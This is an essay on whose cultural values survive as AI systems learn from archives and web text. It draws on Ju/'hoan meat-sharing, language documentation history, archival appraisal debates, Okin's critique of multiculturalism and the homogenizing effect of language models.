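# Whose values survive when AI systems become the main keepers of culture

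## How a community's values reach an AI system

A value is a standard by which people judge what is good, right or worth doing. People state some of their values in proverbs, laws and sermons, and show many more in stories, customs and everyday choices. Children learn values mostly by living among adults who hold them. Writing, schools and broadcasting also pass on values, and AI systems have recently begun to do so as people ask them for stories, explanations of customs, or advice about a quarrel with a brother. These systems learned to answer from a small and uneven part of what humans have said and written.

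Nearly all of these systems use a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. How well its answers represent a community depends on choices made by many people, some of them decades before anyone planned to train a model.

### A rule about meat

The Ju/'hoansi, called the !Kung Bushmen in older writing, live in the Kalahari on both sides of the border between Namibia and Botswana. They lived by hunting and gathering until a few decades ago, and a hunter who killed a large animal shared the meat. Marshall (1961), in *Sharing, Talking, and Giving*, wrote that the customs of meat-sharing and gift-giving seemed especially useful in preventing ill will within and between bands. Richard Lee, an anthropologist who did fieldwork with the Ju/'hoansi, wrote in 1978 that they were hostile to stinginess and even more so to arrogance, which a hunter showed by announcing his own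 success. The website Peaceful Societies, at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, summarizes the ethic as "an absolute commitment to sharing everything".

Stories also pass on rules of this kind. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* describes how researchers asked three elders of the Agta, a people of the Philippines, for the tales they normally tell children and each other. Over three nights the elders told four, all about animals or heavenly bodies with human traits. The researchers then collected 89 stories from seven forager societies and classed around 70% of them as being about social behaviour, though that figure depends on their own coding. A recorded story can convey a value without naming it. For example, the researchers read a tale of a wild pig and a seacow as a lesson in equality and friendship, but the tale need not contain either word.

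Next, someone records what people say. The anthropologist Megan Biesele began taping Ju/'hoan folktales, oral history, healing narratives, songs and dreams in 1970. *Ju|’hoan and X’ao-’aen documentation in Namibia* (Biesele, Pratchett and Moon, 2012) describes how native speakers began transcribing and translating the tapes in 2002, on four donated laptops. Working in a word processor, they smoothed out slips and interruptions until the speech read like writing, sometimes without listening to the tape again. In 2008 the project switched to a program that links each line of text to the matching audio, and the transcripts became more faithful and quicker to produce. Even then, the quickest transcriber needed up to two days for ten minutes of audio.

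In early 2011 the project deposited the Ju/'hoan collection in the Endangered Languages Archive, then in London. Archives select, describe and keep records, and control access to them. This one opened the collection in June 2012, under access rules the project had set.

### From the record to an answer

The published accounts of the Ju/'hoansi stop at the archive and the website, so the rest of the route is inferred from how developers generally build models.

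A crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page, can easily copy an English summary of Lee's article from an open page. Recordings that an archive releases only under conditions are harder to reach, though *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026) treats the extraction of data for language models as a problem for all digital archives. The version of the sharing rule most likely to reach an AI system is therefore an outsider's account, written in English several decades ago.

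Developers collect such copies into a corpus, a body of texts or recordings assembled for a purpose, and run filters that remove pages rated too poor to use. They use the remaining text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into short pieces, each a word or part of one. At every point in the text, the model gives each possible next piece a probability, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows. If the model gave the right piece probability *p*, its error is −log *p* (with natural logarithms, about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred). The procedure then shifts the model's weights, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

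If the model has learned the sharing rule, it did so through small changes in its weights that make some continuations more likely than others. Nobody writes the rule into the model. An idea that appears on a dozen pages has far fewer chances to change the weights than one that appears on a million.

A newly pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor adviser. In post-training, developers shape its answers using example answers, ratings from people or other AI systems, and written principles. This stage strongly influences which considerations the model raises when the user hasn't mentioned them. A model can learn a good deal about Kalahari hunters in pretraining, yet its answers may never mention it.

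In an account from the University of Utah, a Ju/'hoan villager in Namibia told researchers how they handle requests on payday. The villager first pays off store debts and buys food and school uniforms, then gives from what remains. If nothing remains, the villager tells friends and family that perhaps there will be something next time. The aim is "to have enough for myself but keep my friends". People there still share the meat of large kills, but such kills have become rare, and they now hold "tea and sugar parties" as well. If a young man in Tsumkwe, the administrative centre of the Ju/'hoan area, asked an AI model what he owes his cousins from his first month's wages, the answer might not fit this account. It might be that he should make a budget and learn to say no, as in much English-language writing about money, or that his people share everything, as in the older ethnography.

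The young man may repeat or post whatever the model answers. If he posts it, a crawler may collect it, and a later model may train on it as though it were evidence about the Ju/'hoansi.

A community's values can now reach many AI systems through search as well as training. When someone asks a question, these systems can search the web or a particular collection. A record consulted this way stays with its keeper, who can correct it or take it down.

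### How language archives grew

The archive in this example belongs to a fairly young kind of institution. *A Brief History of Archiving in Language Documentation, with an Annotated Bibliography* (Henke and Berez-Kroeker, 2016) divides its history into four periods. During the first and longest, which ran until the early 1990s, linguists such as Franz Boas and Edward Sapir left field notes in museums and universities, and the collections grew to include wax cylinders and tapes as recording technology developed. Anyone who wanted to use the material had to travel to it and get permission, which in practice kept out most of the people whose languages it documented. Thousands of hours of recordings never reached an archive and stayed with the researchers who had made them. An ambitious tape archive of the world's languages, begun at Indiana University in the mid-1950s, failed for lack of technical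 support.

In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss warned that linguistics might be remembered for presiding over the loss of 90% of its subject. Language documentation, the branch of linguistics that makes lasting, annotated records of how a community speaks, took shape in the following years. Linguists had traditionally aimed to produce a grammar, a dictionary and a set of texts, but in 1998 Nikolaus Himmelmann defined documentation as recording a community's "linguistic practices and traditions". This matters for values because people apply them in ordinary talk, such as when they tease a boaster or argue over who got the larger share. Funders began to make archiving a condition of their grants.

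Between about 2000 and 2010, language archiving went digital and linguists argued over common standards. Since then, the communities recorded in the archives have become users and, increasingly, managers of them. This change started earlier in some places. By 2005, according to one observer cited by Henke and Berez-Kroeker, Native Americans were using the archives at Berkeley for language and cultural work far more than social scientists were.

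PARADISEC is an archive that three Australian universities run for endangered cultures of the Pacific and beyond. DELAMAN's *PARADISEC*, a profile from the international network of such archives, puts its 2026 holdings at more than 19,000 hours of audio in more than 1,400 languages. The archive has sent copies back to cultural centres and museums across the region. According to a presentation from the Digital Preservation Coalition, many of the languages have no other presence on the web, and PARADISEC has no core funding and depends on grants.

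Very little of this is yet in a form that a text-trained model could learn from. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a Stanford University white paper by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, estimates that one minute of audio can take up to an hour to transcribe by hand. At that rate, PARADISEC's audio alone would take more than a million hours. Speech recognition software can cut the time sharply where it works, but it works best for languages that already have plenty of transcribed speech.

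### Four ways a value can survive

People who ask whether a value will "survive" the spread of AI may have any of four things in mind.

1. The value is *recorded*: a text or recording exists from which someone could learn of it.
2. The value is *usable*: a model can describe it accurately and reason with it, for instance by working out what it implies in a new case.
3. The value is a *default*: a model acts on it when nobody has asked for a particular outlook.
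4. The value is *living*: people hold it, and can argue about it and revise it.

A value can be recorded, usable by a model, a default in the model's answers, or still practised by people, and one of these does not guarantee the others. A value can be recorded on a tape that an archive lends only by permission, without any model having learned from it. A model might explain Ju/'hoan meat-sharing very well to a student who asks, yet still advise every user with a first wage to build up savings before helping relatives. The value is then usable but not a default. A developer could also train a model to urge sharing on everybody after the last people who practised it had stopped. Many values that people still live by are not recorded anywhere.

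Records can sometimes help revive a language. The last speaker of Mutsun, a Native American language of California, died more than forty years before a grammar was published in 1977. The grammar was based on records from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and efforts to revive the language followed. But Mutsun is evidence about a language, and it is less clear whether a moral rule can be revived from records in the same way, since someone has to want to live by it. Even for languages, records are not enough. UNRIC's *Mother Language Day*, an article from a United Nations information centre about the Sámi languages of northern Europe, argues that online content cannot replace teachers, classes and safe everyday places to speak.

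The villager with the store debts has changed the rule about sharing to suit a cash economy but plainly still cares about the rule. This is why the definition of a living value should include revision. Even a model that had learned the ethnography of 1978 perfectly would have missed the change.

### Consent, selection and fixing

Linguists and archivists ran into three difficulties long before AI developers did.

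The first is consent. The people Biesele taped in 1970 could not have agreed to or refused the training of a language model. Henke and Berez-Kroeker report that linguists were already asking in 2007 how a collector can fully inform speakers about uses no one can foresee. Consent matters even more for training because, according to the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), a voluntary commitment for libraries and archives, current methods absorb a collection into a model irreversibly and separate the material from its origins.

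Someone must always decide which villages, speakers, tapes and web pages to keep, and they often choose what is convenient. Pava and colleagues point to the heavy use of Bible translations as training data for languages with little other text, although those translations remind many communities of missionaries and colonial rule.

Archivists and linguists would take "fixing" to mean that a record keeps a tradition as it was at one date while the people carry on changing it. Marshall's readers in 1961 could see the date on the article, but a model blends old and new accounts and may describe the result in the present tense.

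### How much of culture AI keeps today

AI has not yet replaced families, schools, religious bodies and neighbours as the main keepers of culture. Libraries, archives and the open web also help preserve it. More than a billion people, out of just over eight billion worldwide, now use AI, but that figure does not show how many of them ask it about right and wrong rather than about practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

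Coverage of languages is far thinner than the number of users suggests. The 2026 edition of Ethnologue, the standard catalogue, lists 7,170 living languages. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that "living" includes languages that nobody speaks as a first language any more but that a community still identifies with. Pava and colleagues, adapting Ethnologue's 2025 classification, count 33 languages with the full range of digital tools up to virtual assistants. Another 95 have several tools and some speech processing, and 401 have at least some spell-checking, localised software or machine translation. In total, 529 languages have support that a speaker could use. A further 3,304 have only some digital content or the means to encode their writing, and 3,996 show no sign of digital support. The classification includes Latin and adds up to more than the number of living languages,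 so 529 out of 7,170 is not an exact share, but the great majority of languages clearly lack usable support.

These counts measure tools, so they are only a rough guide to values. English-language pages contain a good deal about the Ju/'hoansi, and a language can have a spell-checker but hardly any recorded stories. Some communities may not want to digitise their language, and Pava and colleagues insist that this decision belongs to the speakers.

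AI would become the main keeper of a culture only if people turned to it for stories and moral advice before relatives, teachers and books. Few would go back to the original recordings, so the model's version would be the one in circulation, and models would write much of the text that children and later models learn from. Small communities could reach that point early, even though AI systems have the least information about them. Pava and colleagues describe a loop in which a language without digital tools produces little data, AI systems then work poorly in that language, and its speakers, most of whom also know a larger language, increasingly read and write in the larger one. If they also use the larger language to ask a model about cousins and wages, the answers will start from whatever that model has learned to treat as normal.

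## Deciding which values the record should keep

Recording takes so much labour that nobody will ever record everything, so whoever pays for the work has to decide what it is for. Future historians will need good tapes and notes to understand Ju/'hoan meat-sharing, but these will do little to keep Ju/'hoan children sharing. That requires schools, hunting land and children who care about the practice. The four main arguments for keeping a wide range of values do not all support the same aim.

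### Why keep values that few people hold

The argument from moral uncertainty runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, and a value that few people hold today may turn out to be right, or partly right.
2. People in the future cannot weigh a value if they have no way of learning about it.
3. Keeping a record costs little compared with losing a value that mattered.
4. So people should record a wide range of values, including some that they reject.

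The argument depends mostly on the premise about cost. Roughly, a record is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that later people will need it, *V* is its value to them if they do, and *c* is the cost. Davis (2026), in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, judges that recording a language takes a significant but not enormous one-time effort, plus a little upkeep. Keeping a language in daily use takes far more teaching, materials and children's time, year after year. A small *p* can therefore justify recording a language, but hardly a school system to keep it in use. Nobody can estimate *p* or *V* with any confidence, though, so an archivist can't use the formula to decide which of two dying customs to record first. Uncertainty about values also has limits, since people can be unsure what grown children owe their parents and still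 be quite sure that slavery is wrong.

A related argument is that a society that lets alternative values disappear makes its own moral mistakes harder to correct. Past societies have been confident and wrong about moral questions, and present ones probably are too. People often notice such a mistake because somebody still holds, or can read about, a different view. In the extreme case, called lock-in, one set of values dominates and has become very hard to change. Researchers have begun to model lock-in formally.

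Missionaries made a mistake of this kind on Mornington Island in northern Australia when they forbade the initiation of Lardil men early in the twentieth century. *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a set of essays in the journal *Language*, describes the loss of Damin, a special vocabulary that men learned during initiation. Damin had fewer than 200 words, each covering a whole family of ordinary Lardil words. Five of them were kinship terms. Four would have been tidier, but the fifth preserved a rule about marriage by separating two classes of cousin, one of which included the preferred marriage partners.

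The last fluent user of Damin died some years before the essay appeared. A small record survives, but the linguist Ken Hale wrote that anyone who revived Damin from it would be starting a new tradition, since nobody who lived in the old one is left. It is also too late to find out how the Lardil would have developed Damin by now. Hale thought that recording fading traditions was good and sometimes essential, but that it mattered more to have a world where diverse traditions could keep growing. This seems right if the aim is to correct mistakes, because a tape can prove that an alternative existed, but people can't question it or debate with it. Still, reformers also reach new views without any older tradition, by reasoning or by listening to the people a custom hurts.

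The argument from rights starts from a people's claim to continue its way of life. A stronger group that has suppressed that way of life, or that controls the schools and software it needs to continue, owes help to those who want to continue it. This applies even if the values are not true or useful to anybody else. Davis thinks that efforts to keep a language almost always need the community's own wish to keep it in order to succeed, and that this wish is arguably reason enough for outsiders to help. But people also have a right to give up their way of life, and the argument doesn't justify recording those who would rather be left alone.

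Ways of life also carry knowledge. If some of that knowledge exists nowhere else and disappears when people stop living that way, that is a reason to keep the way of life. Davis quotes a report that a farming people on the Philippine island of Mindoro have forty expressions for types of soil. But a good soil survey could preserve much of this knowledge in English, so the argument mostly supports careful recording.

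The larger claim that each language holds a whole view of the world has less support. Davis describes an experiment in which Russian speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue, matched shades faster when the non-matching shade fell on the other side of that boundary. The effect was real but tiny, averaging 124 milliseconds. Davis also quotes a sceptic who points out that languages encode gender hierarchies and caste distinctions, which many preservationists would be glad to lose.

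### The linguists' dispute

Linguists argued over much of this in the early 1990s, but about languages. In the 1992 essays, Krauss warned that 90% of the world's roughly 6,000 languages would die, or stop being passed to children, within a century. He counted only about 600 as safe, mainly those with at least 100,000 speakers, and the forecast depends heavily on that cut-off. Even the estimates he discussed for the share of languages that children had already stopped learning ranged from 20% to 50%.

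Krauss wanted linguists to document these languages before they disappeared. He also wanted them to support the languages children still spoke through work in schools and politics, and to learn lobbying from conservationists.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged objected in the same journal, in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He praised the others' work but thought their views unsuitable for some of the African countries he knew. Tanzania was using Swahili to build a united nation and saw tribalism as a threat, so he thought a linguist who appeared to help preserve tribalism would be acting irresponsibly. He also described a speaker of Dahalo, a small language of Kenya, who smiled as he explained that his sons spoke only Swahili. Ladefoged asked what right a linguist had to say the father was wrong. Salikoko Mufwene, in *Language Endangerment*, notes that linguists have written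 very little about what people gain and lose by changing languages, and names Ladefoged as an exception.

Nancy Dorian replied in 1993. Kruijt and Turin (2017), in a review of later books, describe her reply as treating language endangerment as deserving sustained academic attention. Dorian also argued that a linguist who stays out of the matter is taking a political position too, and that the descendants of people who gave up a language may come to regret the loss.

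Ladefoged's objection applies much more to lobbying than to documentation. He was studying Dahalo himself, and a father who wants his sons to speak Swahili may be happy to let someone record his own speech. People still disagree about whether parents choose freely and whether they may choose for their grandchildren. The linguist David Crystal, whom Davis quotes, holds that descendants "will not be in any position to choose", so outsiders should make sure that parents know what they are giving up. Gerrit Dimmendaal, who works on African languages, takes nearly the opposite view. According to Kruijt and Turin, he finds it politically condescending to require documentation to include revival, and he sympathises with parents in poor areas who want their children to learn the national language.

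Some evidence suggests that such preferences can change. In the mid-1970s many Hualapai people in Arizona, including teachers, believed that their language could not express abstract ideas. A Hualapai teacher, Lucille Watahomigie, built a bilingual school programme with the linguist Akira Yamamoto, tribal leaders and elders, and in 1981 the school board made it the core curriculum. Low regard for the language had not been a settled preference, but a year later, raising its standing had not yet changed what the children spoke. Watahomigie and Yamamoto report in Hale and colleagues that home visits that year found 92% of pupils came from homes where Hualapai was the main language, yet the children mostly spoke English.

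Neither side's account holds in every case. *Africa's Endangered Languages* (2017) explains that small languages in sub-Saharan Africa mostly lose ground to other local or regional languages, not to those of former colonisers. It lists Swahili in Tanzania among the exceptions, where a national language is the threat. Edwards, in *Language Revitalization and its Discontents*, warns that revival is always difficult and that many past attempts failed because of romantic hopes. Seifart et al. (2018) found that only a few institutions had made the change Krauss called for.

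The question of who may decide applies fully to values, but the dispute itself applies only in part, because a family's language and values can change independently. For example, a family can switch to English and go on sharing meat.

### Values that harm the people who inherit them

Some traditions treat some of their own members badly. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1997) made this point in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, published in *Boston Review*. She recalled that the French argued bitterly in the late 1980s over whether Maghrebi girls could wear headscarves at school. Hardly anyone discussed polygamy, which the state had quietly allowed some immigrant men to practise. When reporters eventually asked the wives, they described polygamy as barely tolerable in their home countries and unbearable in France.

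Okin argues that most cultures subordinate women to some degree, that many minority cultures do so more than the majority around them, and that special rights for a group strengthen whoever already leads it. Protecting a culture can therefore increase its leaders' control over women. Okin wrote of "a real tension" between women's equality and the preservation of endangered groups, and refused to say simply that multiculturalism is bad for women, though a review in Times Higher Education summarized her argument that way.

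The objection applies to records as well as to rights. If collectors ask only a people's recognised leaders what the people value, they will record the leaders' values, and a model may later present these to a girl as what her people believe.

Okin suggested that younger women should take part in negotiations over group rights, because older women may have been drawn into defending the existing order. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thought this resembled "divide and rule", and denied that liberal values are foreign to post-colonial peoples. If he is right about that, a record that leaves out a tradition's own liberals and feminists is inaccurate as well as unfair. Bonnie Honig, another respondent, argued that a practice such as veiling means different things to different women, some of whom gain freedom of movement from it. Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*,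 agreed with Okin that the tension is real but discussed multiculturalism as a form of toleration. People can tolerate a custom without approving of it, but toleration alone does not help a girl who wants to escape it.

These replies make it harder to say who speaks for a community. Kruijt and Turin stress that a community's beliefs about its language change over time and differ among its members. Davis recounts that in 1982 Switzerland's Romansh speakers received a common written form based largely on the biggest of their five dialects, and that speakers of the smaller ones were hostile to it. Views on whom to marry or obey are surely no easier to standardise than a written language. A collector has less need to choose one view than a government does, since a record can hold several at once. It can include both an uncle who defends arranged marriage and a niece who ran away from one, because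 both are evidence of what their people value.

### Keeping a value without endorsing it

Libraries keep sermons defending slavery so that readers can learn who believed them and why, and hardly anyone mistakes this for approval. A model could treat a custom such as bride-price the same way. It could explain the custom, report who objects to it and work out what it would require in a new case, without advising anyone to follow it. In the terms introduced earlier, the value would be recorded and usable but would not be a default.

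This answers much of Okin's objection, because a recording gives no leader new legal powers, but leaders can still quote an official-looking record against reformers. Pretraining also blurs the difference between describing a value and recommending it, since a model learns in the same way from a preacher and from someone quoting a preacher. Developers have to restore that distinction in post-training, and they can do it better when records include who said what, and to whom. Communities that hoped their values would guide the young may also object to having them described neutrally.

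### Where answers should be alike

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts the uses of language models by purpose. Variation in a model's answers counts as error in factual questions and as a hazard where safety is at stake, but it is welcome in creative work. When a model represents people and their values, uniform answers do harm by erasing some groups and stereotyping others. One request can involve several of these purposes. For example, anyone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same warnings about dangerous doses, along with a range of treatments to consider. Dhingra adds that training a model to be safer can make it represent people less well.

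A model should refuse to help someone poison a relative, whatever the user's tradition. It is harder to say what the model should tell a woman whose husband hits her, if her elders would tell her to stay. The elders may see advice to get to safety as a foreign value, even if the developer classes it as safe conduct. The case for giving the same answer in every culture is strong here, because bad advice could get her injured. That case is much weaker for questions about wages or funerals, where a developer who cites "safety" may only be enforcing a custom familiar to them.

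*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that even members of the majority lose when a model's answers converge on their views, because rare cases and people at the margins supply much of what a society learns from. In an experiment with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Rios-Sialer asked for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Even when the opening words made the nurse a man, the model sometimes reworked the story so that the nurse was a woman. The experiment shows a persistent default on one prompt, but it does not measure harm to anyone.

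Better evidence comes from two studies that Dhingra cites. In one, people who used a language model for ideas produced ideas that were more similar to each other's. In the other, essays that people wrote with a post-trained model varied less in meaning than essays written with a model that had only been pretrained. Effects like these could reach users in any group. More similar ideas are not always worse, so the harm to majorities is plausible but unmeasured. Minorities have a more direct complaint, since the default is usually further from their views.

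### How to judge whether the task is done

The questions below are a better guide to which values a record keeps than counts of languages, hours of tape or differently worded answers, because a model can express one value, such as "save before you share", in a hundred ways.

1. Did the keepers say whether they wanted a record, a usable account, a default or a living practice, and do they have evidence for that aim rather than for an easier one?
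2. Could people refuse, and did women, the young and dissenters have a say alongside the leaders?
3. Does the record contain real decisions and quarrels as well as the stated rule, and does it identify who was speaking and when?
4. Would both those who hold the value and those who reject it accept the description as fair?
5. Can a model apply the value to a case outside the record, without urging it on people who never asked, and while keeping the same limits on dangerous help for everyone?
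6. Could a later generation find the record, dispute it, and take up or drop the value for reasons of its own?

A missing record is not always a failure. If the people a rite belongs to hear one another out and decide that it should end with those who know it, a collector respects their decision by not recording it.

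## Choosing whom and what to record

Even with a recorder, permission to use it and money for a year, a linguist can't record everyone in a village all the time. Someone has to decide which people to record, and whether to record them telling stories, giving instructions or chatting over supper. If the linguist records only the best storytellers, anyone who later learns from the archive will learn what those storytellers chose to tell.

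### A record for people with other questions

Linguists used to choose whom and what to record with the aim of writing a grammar. Himmelmann (1998), in *Documentary and Descriptive Linguistics*, argued that describing a language combined collecting data with analysing it, and that the two should be separate because they use different methods. He called the study of data collection documentary linguistics.

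In *Language documentation*, Himmelmann later defined the field's product as "a lasting, multipurpose record of a language". The record should serve people whose questions the collector can't foresee. He gives the example of Hittite, an ancient language whose surviving texts mostly concern government, law, trade and religion, so nobody knows how Hittite teenagers chatted. Readers also can't work out from a grammar and a dictionary how people say good morning or negotiate a marriage. This gap matters for values, because families negotiating a marriage show how much they value a promise or a daughter's wishes.

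Nobody could record everything, and Himmelmann thinks it would be wrong to try, because it would take cameras everywhere and speakers would lose control over what was kept. Collectors therefore have to sample. Himmelmann asks them to record as many kinds of speech event as possible, from baby talk to rituals to disputes between village elders, with enough examples of each. He also wants them to record what speakers can explain about their own language, such as which words are taboo and who counts as which kind of relative. Collectors need both kinds of evidence for values too, because a man may explain the rule about sharing meat, while a recording of the butchering may show him hiding a piece.

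Each recording should come with notes on when and where it was made, who spoke and who else was present. The last is easy to skip, but a niece may describe arranged marriage differently when her uncle is in the room.

Other linguists objected to separating collection from analysis. McDonnell, in *Reflections on linguistic analysis in documentary linguistics*, quotes a 2006 report in which Rhodes and colleagues called the idea "seriously mistaken" because collectors can't tell how much is still missing unless they analyse what they have. Linguists know they have recorded all the sounds of a language when new recordings stop adding any. Himmelmann eventually gave a practical answer, that collectors should do what the community wants and what their own skills allow. For values, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. No one can list a community's values the way they can list its consonants,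 and a collector who never analyses the tapes may record the same rule dozens of times without noticing that nobody on them objects to it.

### Why ordinary talk goes unrecorded

In *Reflections on documentary corpora*, Rice holds that spontaneous conversation should be the centrepiece of documentation. But Rice checked the indexes of thirteen books on fieldwork and endangered languages, and reports that entries for conversation, speech or interaction are still rare.

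The archives show a similar imbalance. Drayton (2025), in *Translating Language Documentation Texts*, examined 1,088 recordings from ten collections in the Endangered Languages Archive, which also holds the Ju/'hoan tapes. Personal narratives and oral histories made up 467 of them, while only 249 were interactive, including interviews. The interactive recordings were also harder to use, because fewer had been translated (48%, compared with 63% of the narratives) or glossed word by word (about a tenth, compared with 38%). Drayton counted recordings rather than hours, and ten collections are a small sample, but larger surveys suggest the same imbalance. DoReCo, a reference collection drawn from fieldwork on 53 languages, contains a hundred-odd hours of audio, which its builders describe as mostly narrative. They looked for recordings with little or no overlapping speech. That is sensible for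 studying sounds, but it also tends to exclude arguments, because people who are arguing talk over each other.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2022), in *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology*, looked for natural conversation and gathered 705 hours in 67 languages, or about ten and a half hours per language. They say such recordings are scarce partly because linguists learned to treat everyday talk as a messy performance of the real system underneath, and partly because it takes a lot of work to transcribe. Seidel (2016), in *Documentary linguistics*, writes that most archive deposits are made "by linguists for linguists". A linguist with a thesis to finish will usually find a story told by one person easier to work with than a conversation.

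Conversation also needs more explanation. McDonnell recorded everyday talk in Besemah, a language of southwest Sumatra, where people rarely use someone's name once that person has children. They say "Refki's mother" or "auntie Refki" instead, and one woman may be called several such names in one conversation. McDonnell repeatedly had to ask local consultants who was meant and why the speaker had chosen that term. Without notes on this, an outsider could understand every word of a complaint about a stingy relative and still not know whose relative it was.

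The case for recording conversation to document values rests mostly on inference, but the inference is strong. Someone telling a traditional tale controls the ending, and the audience usually lets the moral stand. In conversation, other people can answer back, and their replies show which excuses they accept for not sharing and who gets away with breaking the rule to share. Some of the evidence is in laughs and pauses, which is why Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want transcripts to keep laughter, sighs and precise timing. Stories sometimes include dissent, and a formal speech is good evidence of what people think they ought to say. But a collection of only stories and speeches will make most communities seem to agree more than they do.

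More microphones won't entirely solve this, because people behave differently when they know a linguist is recording. Himmelmann recommends that speakers make some of the recordings themselves, since they know when things happen and are less intrusive. Even then, a family may well avoid having its worst arguments while being recorded.

### When the main text is the Bible

Developers of speech software lean even further towards formal language. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that the usual collections for training speech recognition contain audiobooks, Wikipedia sentences read aloud by volunteers, and proceedings of the European Parliament. Most small languages have nothing like these, but missionary organisations have translated the New Testament into many of them and recorded people reading it.

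Meta built its Massively Multilingual Speech project, released in 2023, on recordings of New Testament readings in more than 1,100 languages, with an average of about 32 hours per language. Its researchers first trained a model on roughly 500,000 hours of speech without transcripts, in over 1,400 languages, so that it picked up general patterns in speech sounds. Software matched short stretches of the Bible recordings to the printed text, and the researchers used these pairs to teach the model to transcribe. The finished models could transcribe and speak more than 1,100 languages, and a related one could identify over 4,000. Meta's successor system, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages and draws partly on recordings that native speakers were paid to make.

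The 2023 team checked for two obvious biases. Most of the readers were men, so the team compared error rates on male and female voices and found them similar. The team also tested whether religious training data made the models insert religious words into transcripts of other kinds of speech, and reported that it did not. Meta's explanation was that this type of transcription model has to follow the audio closely, so it can invent much less than a model that composes text.

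These results are useful for anyone who wants a clinic visit transcribed without biblical wording slipping in. They reveal very little about values, since a transcription program gives no advice. Problems arise when developers use the same translations to train a system that translates or writes. The New Testament contains the same stories in all 1,100 languages, so a model can learn from it how a language expresses those stories, but hardly anything about what its speakers argue over at home. For example, translators might have used an old word for an offence against one's kin to mean "sin". If the training data includes that word only in scripture, the model will learn the Christian sense and miss the older one.

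Many speakers of these languages are devout Christians, so a corpus without the Bible would also misrepresent them. But for some languages, little other material is available. A speech recogniser trained on careful reading will also probably cope worse with relatives interrupting one another, so archives that rely on it may transcribe sermons long before they transcribe family arguments.

### Should archivists choose at all?

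Archivists call deciding which records to keep "appraisal", and they have disagreed for a century about who should do it. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought archivists should keep whatever they received rather than choose among it. In his view, records are trustworthy because an office produces them in the course of its work, with no thought of future historians. He thought an archivist who picks out the interesting ones introduces personal judgement and damages the evidence.

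In the United States, Theodore Schellenberg faced far more government paper than anyone could store. He accepted that archivists must choose what to keep, and wanted them to consider a record's value to later researchers as well as to the office that made it. He admitted that no exact standard could determine that value. Stapleton, in *Jenkinson and Schellenberg*, describes the two men as outspoken critics of each other. According to *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal*, archivists usually cast Jenkinson as the passive custodian who wanted to keep everything and Schellenberg as the pragmatist who intervened.

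Jenkinson was right that selection always loses something and that selectors have tastes. But if archivists don't choose, whoever made the records or had room to store them chooses instead, and those people have tastes too. Neither approach could do much for people who left few records. In the 1980s American archivists, Helen Samuels among them, proposed documentation strategies. Archivists would start from a place, an activity or an issue, ask what a good record of it would contain, and work with others to find the missing material, rather than wait for records to arrive. Where no record existed, they might create one, for instance by interviewing people. This is close to what documentary linguists do, and it carries a risk that Jenkinson would have recognised, because the archivist is helping to make the evidence.

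### Four places where people drop out

In *Silencing the Past*, the Haitian anthropologist Trouillot (1995) named four moments when silences enter history. The table pairs each moment with the nearest step in making an AI system and an example of how Ju/'hoan doubts about meat-sharing might disappear at that step. Trouillot was writing about historians, so the last two columns are only an analogy.

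| Trouillot's moment | Nearest step in AI | How the doubts could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Making of sources | People write, record or post something | The linguist tapes only hunters who approve of the rule |
| Making of archives | Developers gather and filter a corpus | A doubter's tape exists, but nobody has transcribed it |
| Making of narratives | A trained model composes an answer | The model has learned both views and gives the commoner one |
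| Making of history "in the final instance" | Users, schools and later models repeat the answer | Children learn that their people always agreed |

Trouillot warned that the moments overlap in real time, and in AI they plainly do, because a posted answer can become a source for the next model. More practically, he argues that different kinds of silence need different remedies, and he uses the Haitian Revolution to show this. One chapter concerns a former slave who became a colonel in the revolution and whom later generations forgot. Enough evidence about him survived in known sources that Trouillot could tell his story by rearranging it. Western neglect of the revolution as a whole went deeper, Trouillot argues, because observers at the time found a successful slave revolt unthinkable, so the sources themselves already treated it as insignificant.

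The same difference matters to a developer. If a model has learned the doubters' view but rarely includes it in its answers, a better question or further training may bring it out. But no adjustment to the model can recover what the doubters thought if nobody recorded it, though a fluent model can easily generate a made-up version.

### Collecting with a mission

Most developers have gathered text much as Jenkinson's archivist received boxes, by taking whatever was there. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, call this laissez-faire collecting and urge machine learning researchers to adopt the more active methods of archives. They argue that material that is easy to collect has already been through a selection. Gestapo officers, for example, burned their files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. Women in the United Arab Emirates face a stigma against photographing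 their faces, so a collection of online portraits will contain too few of them.

Their main example is WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. OpenAI collected about eight million documents by following links from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three from users' votes. Reddit's users were, in effect, doing the appraisal when they voted. A 2013 survey had found that the site's American users were more likely than others to be male, young and urban.

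Jo and Gebru would begin by stating in a mission statement whose lives or language the collection is for. They would then set out where to look in a more detailed policy, and trained staff would judge each batch of material against it and record their reasons. As an example, they drafted a mission statement for a collection that would supplement WebText with English from Americans who seldom write online. Collectors would approach community-run archives, send recording kits to rural areas and gather oral histories. Contributors could mark material as sensitive and say who may use it, as they already can on Mukurtu, a platform built for Indigenous communities.

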